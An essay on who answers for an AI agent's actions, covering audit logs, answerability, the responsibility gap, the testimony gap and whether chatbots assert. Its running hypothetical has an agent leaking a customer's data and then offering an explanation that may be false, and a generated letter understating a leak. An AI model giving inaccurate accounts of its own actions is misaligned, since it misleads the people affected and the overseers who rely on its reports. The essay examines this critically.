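# Who answers for the account of what an AI system did: human testimony, answerability and audit records

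## What it means to give an account of an event

An account of an event is a statement of what happened, why it happened and on whose authority, given to someone entitled to ask. Employers want an account after a mistake, courts want one after an injury, and regulators want one after a breach. They usually start by asking the person who acted. This is harder with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as sending messages or changing files, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent may deal with dozens of items an hour, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a person who reviewed every item would lose the benefit of delegating the work.

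*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary case. A company's agent looks up customer records, queries an outside service, then writes and sends an email on behalf of its human operator. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed private information. If that information was another customer's data, the recipient, the other customer and the company's managers will all want to know what happened.

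If a clerk had sent the email, her managers would ask her what happened. She might reply that she had both customers' files open, copied a paragraph from the wrong one, and sent the message unchecked because her supervisor wanted the queue cleared by five. Her reply could be false, since people misremember and cover for themselves. But her managers can question her further, check her reply against the mail server's records, and discipline her if she lied. She also saw the files, received the instruction and had the reasons for acting as she did, so they can learn a good deal from one conversation with her.

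With the agent, that ground is spread across the log, the agent itself and the operator. The log is a record of events that software makes automatically as it runs. The agent will produce an explanation if asked. The operator may have first heard of the email from the complaint.

### Events, reasons and authority

The question "What happened?" combines three questions: which events occurred, why they occurred, and who authorised them. People rarely separate them because the clerk can address all three.

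A reasonably complete log shows much of what happened, including the records the agent opened, the text it sent, the address it sent it to, and the times of these actions. It often doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. If an agent retrieved two records and then sent one customer another customer's details, the search tool may have returned the wrong match, the operator may have worded an instruction badly, or an employee may have earlier pasted the other customer's details into a note in the recipient's file.

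An explanation gives the reasons for what happened by identifying a cause, such as a search tool that matched on surname alone. Engineers can work one out by studying the system, or the agent can offer one, though whether anybody should believe the agent's version is a large, separate question. Even a correct explanation leaves open the question of authority, because the other customer still would not know who allowed an agent with such a tool to write to the public unsupervised.

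Security engineers have long treated authority as a separate matter. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes a design principle from the US standards institute NIST that security-relevant actions must be traceable "to the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". Azarang writes about releasing AI systems into use, but the paper's conditions for a valid authorisation also work well for accounts of what a system did. The person who gave the authorisation must have had the right to give it, it must cover the system actually deployed, and it must come in the right order relative to the evidence behind it. A manager who approved the agent for appointment reminders in March has not thereby approved it for billing queries in June. Azarang concedes that such a check is formal, so passing it does not show whether the approver considered the decision or just clicked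 through.

Testimony is a statement that a speaker offers to others as true and takes responsibility for. The log may contain an approval under the operator's user name, but she has to say what she thought she was approving and what her manager had told her she could approve. Testimony can also cover events and reasons, as the clerk's did, but only as far as the speaker knows them, and the operator did not watch the agent open the files.

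Other writers divide the account differently. Nian and colleagues ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They have no separate question about reasons, and a compliance verdict hardly needs one, because sending a stranger's data breaches the company's rules whatever the reason. Reasons matter for deciding whether anyone was at fault and for preventing a repeat. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework now under revision, pairs transparency with "what happened", explainability with "how" and interpretability with "why". It has no fourth term for authority and includes who made which decisions under transparency.

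### Accountability as answerability

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can question it and impose consequences. The definition goes back to the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, and *No One to Blame* (2026) applies it to AI agents. In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) similarly describe a relation in which one party must justify its conduct to a forum, which supervises, asks questions and passes judgement based on that justification. They treat this relation as answerability, which means being properly asked for an account and owing a truthful one. They say it has three necessary conditions, which the clerk example illustrates.

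The parties must recognise each other's authority. The company lets the clerk write in its name, and she accepts that the company will hold her to account for how she does it. Otherwise, anything she reported would be a favour. She must also be open to questioning by others, because somebody who answers only to her own conscience may be morally responsible but is not accountable. Finally, her power must be limited. She cannot use her access to the files as she pleases, because someone can monitor how she uses it and evaluate the result.

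When an AI agent takes a person's place, the limit on power is the easiest condition to reproduce, since the company can cut off the agent's access in a minute. Interrogation is possible in the limited sense that people can type questions. Recognition of authority is much harder to establish, because it is unclear what it would mean for software to accept that it owes anyone an answer. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield, 2026) treats software that gives and demands accounts as a research programme still to be carried out.

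For simplicity, Novelli and colleagues treat the party who delegates the work and the party who receives the account as the same, while noting that they can differ. They differ in the email case, where the company delegated the correspondence but the customer whose data leaked has perhaps the best claim of anyone to an answer, though she delegated none of it. Baum and colleagues explain a claim like hers in terms of standing. People whose interests the person in charge had a duty to protect have the power to oblige that person to respond.

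It is hard to say who that person is. Novelli and colleagues list seven features of any accountability relation: the context, the conduct in question, the party who must answer, the forum, the standards, the procedure and the consequences. Most of these are easy to identify for the email, but the party who must answer could be the operator, her manager, the company that put the agent to use (the deployer) or the company that made it available (the provider), and each can say that another should answer.

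Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, argues that putting answerability into practice requires records of how a system operated and how its makers created it. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) adds that records of what a system did mechanically have to connect with why its makers built it that way. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* asks those who develop or run AI systems to ensure traceability so that they can respond to inquiries. Kroll also argues that records are not enough, because nobody has answered for the system if people ignore the records, never see them or fail to act on them.

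The computer-science and philosophical literatures use "accountability" to mean two different things. Nian and colleagues hold that an agent system cannot be accountable unless it is auditable, meaning that it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. On their definition, accountability is possible once an auditor can determine from the record alone, without asking anyone, whether the system broke a policy and which chain of people and components lay behind it. They are right that an inquiry needs evidence, and which fields a record needs is a serious question. But an auditor could use the log to reach a correct verdict on the email and file it without anyone having given the other customer an answer.

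### Blame, liability, transparency and explanation

Answerability is easy to confuse with its neighbours, because in the clerk's case they tend to arrive together.

It can be proper to ask someone to account for an event even if she is not to blame for it. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent manages her correspondence and, by declining low-priority meetings over some weeks, quietly cuts a student off from supervision. She owes the student an answer. She may justify the pattern by showing that the agent was right to rank other commitments higher, or she may excuse it by explaining that her instructions should have singled out supervision but she could not reasonably have known that they failed to. If either reply holds up, blame would be out of place. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) makes the same point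 with the example of friends who ask why someone turned down a job because they want to understand the decision, perhaps with no thought of judging it.

How far answerability extends is disputed. The philosopher David Shoemaker ties it to a person's judgement, so someone who gave an AI agent flawless instructions and could not have foreseen the harm has no judgement to revise and therefore nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues reply that she is still answerable, even without fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. This reply is convincing if she chose to delegate and set the terms, but weaker if she is an operator whose employer gave her an agent that was already configured.

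An organization can be legally liable for a failure without anyone having to answer for it, as Kroll's account of the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows. Thirty-seven seconds after launch on 4 June 1996, software tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format and crashed. The standby and active copies were running the same computation and failed one after the other. Bad data reached the guidance software, and the rocket swung off course and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million. Investigators traced the failure to that one conversion. The European Space Agency was clearly liable for the cost, but the inquiry spread responsibility so widely over programmers, designers, test engineers and managers that no individual or team had to answer for the failure directly. Liability is a debt to whoever suffered the harm, and a debtor can pay without explaining anything. The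 company in the email case could compensate the other customer the same afternoon without telling her what happened.

Kroll illustrates the limits of transparency with a lottery. Everyone understands the rule, which is to pick one entry at random. But the operator of a computerised lottery can run the draw a million times in private and publish the run in which a friend wins. The public cannot tell, because any random result looks as plausible as any other. Knowing the rule is therefore not enough. The public also needs a process that makes departures from the rule detectable, and somebody who answers for them. NIST writes that accountability presupposes transparency, which is compatible with Kroll's view that transparency is an instrument of accountability and often insufficient on its own.

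With AI, giving an account is most often confused with technical explanation, because so much of the research on opaque systems aims to provide such explanations. Government offices routinely account for their decisions without describing what happened in the officials' brains. They give reasons at a level useful to the person asking, and Kroll observes that a description in terms of neurons would be too complex to mean anything. In the supervision example, the student is still owed an answer even if the group leader cannot reconstruct what the agent weighed when it declined the meetings. The leader may have only an acknowledgement and an apology to offer, but she has to offer them.

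The duty to answer for an event remains even without a usable record. This need not contradict the claim that there is no accountability without auditability, because without such a record the person who owes the answer loses most of the means of giving it and has to guess or admit that she does not know.

### The responsibility gap

Much of this debate descends from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. This works tolerably for ordinary machines. The manual specifies what the device will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the result. If the device departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Sometimes nobody is responsible. When a technician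 on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, society treats the loss as an accident and bears the cost.

Machines that learn in use enlarge that last category. Matthias describes a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can truthfully say that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery and that no one could have predicted this behaviour. The responsibility gap consists of cases where a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines it more generally as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign to anyone and the amount that, according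 to strong intuitions, someone should bear.

The same defence could be made about the email, since the operator did not write it, the provider had never heard of either customer, and the deployer could not have predicted that particular draft. But it is mainly a defence against blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias identified a gap in culpability and that there are at least three others. The first is in accountability between persons, as when a doctor who relied on an AI system cannot explain her diagnosis to the patient. The second arises when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens, and the third when designers and users do not see, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the problem, since bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in culpability long before.

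Matthias's opening leaves room for this. He writes that calling a person responsible can mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a fit object of resentment, censure or praise. Lack of control is a strong reason not to resent someone, but a much weaker reason not to ask her for an explanation. The operator who could not have foreseen the email can still say how she set the agent up and what she had permission to let it do, and she owes a true reply. She may not be able to say why the other customer's data ended up in the draft. If she passes on the agent's explanation instead, there may be no one who answers for the truth of what the machine put out, a problem Sparrow and Flenady call the testimony gap.

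## The argument that a person must stand behind a machine's statement

Suppose the operator asks the agent why it sent the email, and the agent replies that its search tool matched the two customers by surname. She copies the reply into a letter to the customer whose data leaked. The customer now has a statement of what happened, and it may be correct. But the operator doesn't know whether it is, and if it turns out to be false, she will say she only passed on the system's reply.

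Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a statement like this cannot justify anyone's belief until some person takes responsibility for its truth. The argument has five steps:

1. To assert something is to act. The speaker takes on a commitment to defend the claim with reasons if someone challenges it.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment.
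3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
4. A machine therefore asserts nothing, and its output is not testimony.
5. Its output can therefore justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Sparrow and Flenady call accepting that responsibility vouching. They write that if nobody vouches for the output, it is "evidentially worthless", and that holding someone to it who had no means of checking it may be unjust. They think philosophers have overlooked this problem because they look at what machines do and forget how often a machine only "tells" people something. In their military example, an AI system that supplies lists of targets that soldiers then routinely attack is no less troubling than one that fires the weapon itself. Asking who answers for the killing also means asking who answers for the statement that these are the right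 people to attack.

### Assertion as a commitment

The account of assertion comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. He locates a claim's meaning in what follows from it and what it rules out, whereas a more traditional view holds that a sentence has meaning because it expresses a mental picture of some state of the world. Anyone who says that an object is made wholly of copper ought also to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. No object can be wholly copper and wholly aluminium, but a speaker can still say that one is both. She would be doing something wrong, and for Brandom that makes assertion a matter of norms, which people maintain by holding one another to them.

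He compares conversation to keeping score. Each party tracks what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. Nobody can grant herself an entitlement, just as nobody can make herself a good chess player by thinking she is one. A chess player needs recognition from people whose judgement of chess she respects. When the clerk who sent a similar email herself says that she copied a paragraph from the wrong file, she commits herself to having had both files open. If the server's records show that she opened only one, she has to withdraw the statement or explain the discrepancy.

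Richard Moran, whom Sparrow and Flenady cite only in passing, reaches a similar view by asking what a listener gets from being told something. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argues that a speaker's words give a reason to believe what she says because she openly assumes responsibility for its truth. Peter Graham, reviewing Moran's *The Exchange of Words* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives an example. If you see your host walk to the fridge, obviously after another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it. If he tells you there is beer in it, he also gives you an assurance, and with it the right to complain if there is none. According to Moran, someone who overhears him gets the same reason to believe him but not the right to complain.

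This may not be true of all assertion. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, describes the idea that asserting involves a commitment to truth as influential, but there are awkward cases. Nickel observes in *Assurance views of testimony* that a student answering an exam question asserts something without expecting anyone to rely on it. Graham points out that small children tell us where their toys are but rarely, if ever, assure us of anything. He adds that a hedged assertion is still an assertion, whereas nobody can give a hedged assurance. He concludes that assuring is one of several ways of telling.

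That seems right, but it does little to weaken the argument when it is applied to accounts of what an AI system did. Unlike an examiner, a customer who asks a company what happened to her data wants a statement she can act on, and complain about if it proves false. Even someone who rejects the commitment view of assertion in general can therefore accept it for this kind of statement.

### The child and the parrot

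Brandom describes a two-year-old who walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire. She doesn't grab her favourite toy and run, or know that she should. Brandom concludes that she does not understand what she has said and so cannot mean it. Sparrow and Flenady use the case to show that a claim is tied to actions as well as to other claims, and that listeners may disregard a speaker who won't act on her words.

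The example shows only that a speaker must understand what she is saying, whereas their argument requires that others be able to hold her responsible for it. An older child who runs out of the kitchen shouting "fire" understands the word and acts on it. Few adults would seriously hold her to account if she had mistaken steam for smoke, but she has surely told them something. Even the toddler's announcement would lead most parents to check the stove.

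In a footnote, Sparrow and Flenady apply the same test to ChatGPT. They write that it could report that a red thing is coloured and is not green, but it could not stop when a light turned red, or be responsible for failing to stop. The point about stopping is no longer convincing, because driverless cars stop at red lights and AI agents routinely act on the text they generate, which is why the question about the email arises. The argument therefore depends on the claim about responsibility.

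Sparrow and Flenady have their own explanation of why machines cannot bear responsibility. They argue that to hold someone responsible, we must be able to imagine her feeling remorse, and that we rely on her face and tone of voice to distinguish remorse from mere irritation at being caught. If a machine looks like a filing cabinet, nothing could settle which of the two it felt, or whether it felt anything. They admit that this explanation is controversial, and their argument does not depend on it. The argument works with any account on which machines are not responsible agents, such as the view that computers have no intentions or that they are simply tools. Most writers on the subject hold such an account, although whether an AI system could ever assert something in its own right is still disputed.

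The parrot matters more because it bears directly on evidence. Someone has trained it to squawk "Rawk! That is red!" whenever it sees something red, and it gets this right every time. Brandom says that the bird is "functioning at most as a measuring instrument". It reliably responds to red things, but its squawk does not commit it to the thing being coloured and not green, as saying "that is red" would commit a person. Sparrow and Flenady think the outputs of AI systems are like the squawks.

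But Brandom also allows, in a footnote, that a listener can infer from the parrot's squawk that there is something red in front of it, because the two reliably go together. He compares the squawk to a photocell's response to light. When a person reports that something is red, the listener can use the claim itself as a premise in her own reasoning, whereas with the parrot she has only the fact that it squawked and whatever she knows about its record.

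This gives a listener in the next room who knows that record enough for a well-founded belief. The squawk is good evidence, though it isn't testimony. The same may be true of a machine's output, so the fifth step does not follow from the fourth unless Sparrow and Flenady can show that evidence from machines, like testimony, depends on someone vouching for it.

### Thermometers

People rely on instruments all the time without anyone answering for each reading. A nurse sees 39.2 degrees on a thermometer and calls the doctor. The reading seems to give her reason to believe the patient has a fever, even if nobody has taken responsibility for the number.

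Sparrow and Flenady reply that in almost every case where we seem to rely on a machine, we are really relying on a designer, a manufacturer or perhaps a regulator who has already vouched for it. The gap lies further back in the chain of justification, where we don't notice it. This is plausible as a description of hospitals. The nurse has probably never tested the thermometer, and she trusts it because she trusts the people who made it and maintain it.

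It is less plausible as a claim about evidence in general. If she found an unmarked thermometer in a drawer, tested it in melting ice and boiling water every day for a month, and got the right reading each time, she would have good reason to trust it within that range, even though nobody had vouched for it. Sparrow and Flenady would say that she is responsible for the conclusion she has drawn. She is, but people are responsible in that sense for any conclusion they draw from any evidence, including smoke and footprints, which nobody has to vouch for.

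The reply about manufacturers establishes only that people vouch for an instrument's reliability, which is different from vouching for a particular reading. Suppose the manufacturer, which knows nothing about this patient, claims that 99 readings in 100 are accurate to within a tenth of a degree. If the reading of 39.2 is two degrees too high, that claim may still be true, because it allows for one bad reading in a hundred. The nurse accurately reported what the display showed, so the reading can be wrong without anyone having said anything false.

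Sparrow and Flenady do not clearly choose between the two. They write that a person turns a machine's output into a judgement by putting it forward as her own commitment, which suggests that someone must answer for each statement that anyone uses. But they also say that, when challenged, she should justify the judgement by giving her reasons for believing that the machine's outputs are reliable. Replying that "the machine said so" would only excuse her. By the end of the paper they accept that she may not need to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that a person whose peers respect her judgement has observed the machine to be reliable over time.

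A laboratory example suggests which statements a person must stand behind. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, considers a test for lead exposure that involves an assay reading, a calibration log, a database entry and a clinician's statement that the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. Only the clinician's statement may count as an assertion. The other three items make that assertion possible and let people check it. Nobody has to vouch for the thousands of readings the equipment produces in a year, but when the clinician tells a patient that there is lead in the sample, she takes responsibility for that one result.

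This rule seems sensible for AI agents too. A log of the agent's work may have thousands of entries, and no one needs to stand behind each of them. But someone should stand behind the letter to the customer, because in it the company is telling her something.

According to Sparrow and Flenady, a person who vouches for a machine usually needs some way of checking whether it is working properly. She also needs standing among people who can judge her, which might come from membership of a professional body or a record of sound decisions. The wider community decides whether to accept her word, and it can change its mind, much as later judges in a common-law system can overturn a precedent. Because that acceptance can be withdrawn, Sparrow and Flenady think people can only plaster over the testimony gap, not close it.

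### If reliability is all that matters

Many readers will find Brandom's ideas unhelpful. They may think that only the likelihood that a machine's output is true matters, not whether a person is willing to stand behind it.

The literature on testimony gives them some support. Nickel notes that a verbal guarantee does not by itself put the hearer in a better position, since the speaker could be lying, careless or incompetent. A standing objection to views like Moran's is that an assurance may entitle the listener to believe the speaker as a matter of conversational manners, even when the belief is quite likely to be false. An operator who signs the agent's explanation without being able to check it adds no evidence that it is true.

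Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, accepts Sparrow and Flenady's point that someone must take responsibility for a machine's output before it can serve as a justification, but distinguishes taking responsibility for a claim from having grounds for it. A person can take responsibility without having any grounds, and a machine can supply grounds even if nobody takes responsibility. Jülich wants AI systems in high-stakes settings to attach a certificate to every flat assertion or denial, setting out grounds that an auditor can check and the public can dispute. If the grounds don't settle the matter either way, the system should return "Undetermined".

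Vouching can still matter to someone who cares only about reliability. A speaker who knows that her listeners may hold her to what she says has a motive to check it first, which makes her statements more likely to be true. Nickel calls this "dependence-responsiveness". It works only if she can check and would mind being wrong, in which case her word is evidence because she checked before giving it.

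A person can also fit her answer to the listener's needs. In an example that Nickel develops, Henrik wants to know whether some leftovers are still edible. He has a device that reads Serena's brain waves and correctly detects that she believes they are. This may not help him, because he has recently had food poisoning and his standards are stricter than hers. If he asks her, she can take that into account before she answers. Similarly, a query to the company's system might return no other records that left the building, under whatever definition of "left" a programmer chose. An employee answering the customer can consider whether the customer would say the file had left the building when the contractor saw it on a shared screen.

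None of this gives the agent's own explanation the standing of a thermometer reading. According to *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), people also treat AI systems much like informants, whose word they engage with, rather than like thermometers or database queries. If so, the customer may read a fluent explanation as though someone had checked it.

### A single past event

The nurse can test the thermometer in the ice again, but the company cannot rerun the event in which the email was sent. It could give the agent the same instruction, but the customer files may have changed since, and the model may produce different text from the same input. In any case, a second run would be a new event, so it might show what the agent tends to do but not what it did that day.

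According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a chain of testimony has to end in a speaker who knows directly, for example by perception. The clerk was such a speaker when she sent the email herself. When the agent sent it, the customer can trace the letter back to the operator and the operator's statement back to the agent, but no person in that chain saw what happened. Whoever vouches for the letter is therefore not a witness, and can say only where the information came from and why she trusts it.

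Instruments record unrepeatable events all the time, so the uniqueness of an event is no barrier to machine evidence. A seismograph can show that an earthquake struck at 3.14 in the morning when nobody was awake to feel it. Its trace is good evidence because the earthquake produced it and the device was working. A log entry that software wrote as the agent opened a file has a similar connection to the event, but an explanation that the agent composes the next day may have no such connection.

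Reynolds makes the same point about the lead test. The sentence "the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has strong support when it comes from a calibrated assay whose errors would show up in later checks. It has very little support when a language model produces it because numbers of that size are common in such reports. Reynolds calls the well-supported sentence more "answerable", meaning that the facts can correct it, not that a person owes an answer for it.

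Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, applies a test of this kind to what language models say about their own minds, asking whether a statement refers to the thing it claims to report and whether that thing caused it. Šekrst followed two families of models through 66 stages of their initial training and examined about 90,000 passages of generated text. The stock wording that models use to deny having minds was almost absent from the huge body of text they first trained on, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers used afterwards. A denial with that history is poor evidence about what is happening inside the model, whether or not it is true.

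Past reliability is also a weaker guide to single events than it seems. As Jülich notes, many statistical guarantees hold for a class of outputs without supplying grounds for any particular output. Measured accuracy can also depend heavily on the class chosen. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 emails and explains each one, and 100 of the explanations are false, so 99 per cent are accurate. If 50 of the emails went wrong, and 40 of the false explanations concern those 50, then the agent's explanations of the emails anyone is likely to ask about are only 20 per cent accurate. The figures are invented, but the pattern is easy to imagine, because whatever confused the agent when it wrote an email may still confuse it when it explains that email.

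So the customer needs evidence about this email, such as the query the search tool received or the note somebody left in her file. Somebody has to find that evidence, compare it with the agent's explanation, and report how far the two agree. This is a strong practical reason to put a person in charge of the account, and it does not depend on Brandom. But the work does not require a person, since another AI system could do much of the searching, perhaps faster and better than the operator.

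### No one to hold to it

The customer might complain that the letter gives her no reason to believe it, or that nobody can be held to it if it is false. The phrase "testimony gap" covers both complaints. Sparrow and Flenady's argument treats them as one, because on Brandom's account a claim that nobody can be made to defend is not a claim.

A person can have good evidence for a machine's statement and still need someone to answer for it if it is false. Suppose a company has an AI system write its letters to customers about data leaks, and 999 in every 1,000 are accurate. One customer reads in her letter that only her address leaked. In fact her bank details leaked too, and because she believed the letter, she left her account open and lost money. She had an excellent reason to believe it, but she still has a grievance and needs someone to take it to.

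If an employee had told the customer the same thing, she could have gone back to the employee. Philosophers of testimony call this passing the buck. In Nickel's example, Frost tells a friend that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If a third person challenges the friend's belief, the friend can say that Frost told him, and it is then up to Frost to defend it. Someone who relies on an instrument that nobody stands behind can't refer the challenge to anyone. If the company treats its letter as a mere instrument reading, the customer has to bear the consequences of a statement that the company chose to send her.

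The moral complaint needs much weaker premises than the epistemic one. It requires only that the customer is entitled to an answer and that the answer must come from someone who can owe her one. It needs no theory of meaning, and it is compatible with machines providing first-rate evidence. But satisfying the complaint does not improve the customer's evidence. If a manager signs a letter she knows nothing about, the customer has someone to blame but no more reason to believe the letter.

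Some questions for whoever is responsible are about justification rather than reliability. Jülich imagines a citizen who asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. The citizen may accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms and still want to know why the threshold for "serious" is $500,000. The institutions that set the threshold have to defend it. Sparrow and Flenady make a similar point about crime-prediction software. An expert may be able to testify that it works reliably, while people in a heavily policed neighbourhood ask why the police are using it to justify arrests there.

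## Who can answer: the AI system, the company or a named person

The customer whose data leaked could question the agent, the company that used it, or the employee who signed the letter, and any of them would probably reply. But she needs a reply from somebody who owes her the truth and can find it out.

### The AI system

If she asked the agent, it would reply within seconds, give reasons, and withdraw a claim if she showed it to be wrong. Sparrow and Flenady hold that none of this amounts to assertion. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think the opposite view is worth considering. People use chatbots largely because the output is informative often enough, so informing people is arguably part of its purpose. Chatbots also seem to state, ask, warn and pretend. Users complain when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, but not when they asked it for a short story. A chatbot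 will usually defend a statement, explain it, and retract it if the evidence contradicts it, which is what listeners expect from a person who has asserted something.

The point about function comes from Butlin and Viebahn (2025), though their paper *AI assertion* concludes that language models cannot assert. In their view, an entity can assert only if its outputs have "descriptive functions" (roughly, the function of representing how things are) and the people it deals with can sanction it. After its initial training, a model produces likely text, and its outputs lack this function. Developers then adjust many models to give correct answers, which may give their outputs the function, but these models still don't meet the sanction requirement.

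Williams and Bayne take that requirement to mean that listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can track a chatbot's credibility, and training on human ratings arguably makes some models sensitive to it. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for the model, because it seems to have no interests. They imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting bad readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to its users' judgements, but nobody would say that the users had punished it.

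This is the right requirement to stress when someone wants an account of a past event, whatever its merits as a theory of assertion. If the agent's explanation of the email is false, the company can retrain the agent or switch it off, and future explanations may improve, but the customer still has nobody to hold responsible for breaking their word to her.

Newer systems and experiments have weakened other objections to the view that chatbots can make assertions. One objection was that a system trained only on text cannot understand words such as "red", but Williams and Bayne point out that leading systems now process images and sound. Another was that chatbots have no beliefs, but Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark in which two LLaMA models showed what looks at least somewhat like belief. A pattern of internal activity tracked whether a statement was true, and when the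 experimenters shifted that activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present-day language models cannot pass on knowledge in the way that human assertion does. The objection is about respect, so greater fluency would not remove it. A cooperative speaker shows her listener respect by caring about getting things right for her, and people who show us respect in a shared activity are owed respect in return. Almotahari argues that we owe these models no such respect, so they cannot be showing us the respect that passing on knowledge in this way requires. Readers who are unsure whether we owe these systems anything will be equally unsure about the conclusion.

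Williams and Bayne take a middle position, classing what chatbots produce as proto-assertion, meaning speech that has only some of the features of assertion or has them only in part. They put toddlers' speech in the same category. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today has not clearly asserted that she went to the zoo, but she has done something close to it. This view is plausible and explains why people's intuitions about chatbots conflict, but it does not identify anyone the customer can hold responsible. If a toddler tells the neighbours that the garden gate is shut, and their dog gets out through it, they will complain to her parents.

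In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) suggest a different label, quasi-testimony. A machine's output is quasi-testimony if the machine's makers designed it to resemble human testimony and it conforms to a norm like those that govern testimony in the same setting. In their example, airport passengers learn the gate number from a loudspeaker in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement, so it seems arbitrary to call only the employee's announcement an assertion.

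Freiman and Miller reject a stricter test, on which a machine can assert only if it is capable of insincerity. Some machines would pass even that test. An engineer told them that when a call centre's recording tells callers they are third in line, the designers may have chosen the number to stop people hanging up, though in that case it is the designers who deceive the caller. In the later *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) assigns responsibility for the truth of AI-testimony to the "many hands" behind the system, but leaves open how to divide it among them. Labels such as AI-testimony help to explain how a passenger can learn something from a loudspeaker, but they don't identify whom to complain to if the passenger goes to the wrong gate.

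In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr thinks there is a deeper problem, which Löhr calls the speech act responsibility gap. Like Moran, Löhr holds that a speaker owes the truth of a statement to the listener she addresses, not to everyone who might hear it. Conversations with chatbots appear to create many such obligations, yet nobody seems to bear them. This gap is closely related to the testimony gap, but it concerns what the speaker owes the listener, not whether the listener has a justified belief.

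Löhr concludes that either chatbots do not speak at all, in which case we have no language for what they do, or we must widen our notion of responsibility so that they can bear some of it. Löhr prefers the second option.

The first option seems easier to accept than Löhr suggests. Drivers say that the satnav told them to turn left without needing a theory of whether it spoke. The second option would do little for the customer. Even if everyone agreed that the agent itself owed her a true explanation, it would have no money to compensate her and no job to lose if the explanation were false, so she would still turn to the company. An apology from the agent would not settle much either. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz observe that apologies express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, whereas chatbots produce the wording of an apology because people do. A customer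 who received such an apology might reasonably wonder whether anyone at the company knew about her complaint.

### The company

Many philosophers would say that the company speaks through its AI system. On the proxy view, which Nickel proposed in 2013, a machine can speak on behalf of a person or organisation that bears the responsibility. Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour, where the request is the father's even though his daughter says the words. Green and Michel (2022) similarly treat the output of language systems as proxy speech for the people and organisations behind them.

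Löhr accepts this for simple cases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you the apology. Löhr also imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. You ask it to turn on the oven at six, it replies "Ok, sure!", and you come home to cold food. Amazon's technicians inspect the device, find no defect, and remind you that the manual said it would take about a year to learn your habits. Amazon answers for the product, but Löhr argues nobody there stands behind that "Ok, sure!", since nobody chose it, controlled it or could have predicted it.

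That is a good objection to treating every sentence from a chatbot as its maker's assertion, but it has less force when a company uses an agent to write to the public. The oven's owner bought a learning device after reading a warning about it, whereas the customer whose data leaked had agreed to nothing similar, and the company wrote to her under its own name about its own conduct. Williams and Bayne concede that a principal, the party on whose behalf the proxy speaks, is easier to find in a case like this. Green and Michel give the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses all of them.

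Even then, the comparison with human proxies is imperfect. Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn distinguish a proxy who reads out a script from one who has some freedom in what to say. The principal chooses the words of a script, but a proxy with more freedom makes his own claims about what the principal thinks, so he must be able to assert things himself. An agent that composes a letter fits neither description, because nobody at the company chose the sentence "only your address was disclosed" and, on most views, the agent cannot assert it.

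The company's responsibility can therefore depend on its decision to communicate in this way, but not on its having meant the sentence. A German court took roughly this approach in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the summaries that its AI system writes above search results. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". On that reasoning, Google's liability doesn't depend on whether anyone there had read the summary.

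### What a company can know

Making a company answerable does not give it knowledge of what happened, but companies routinely know and state things that no employee knows. For example, a supermarket chain reports the value of its stock although no one person has counted the goods in every shop. Hundreds of people count their own shelves, software adds up the figures, and the finance department publishes the total. The company is entitled to state that total because it has a procedure for producing it and people who check the procedure.

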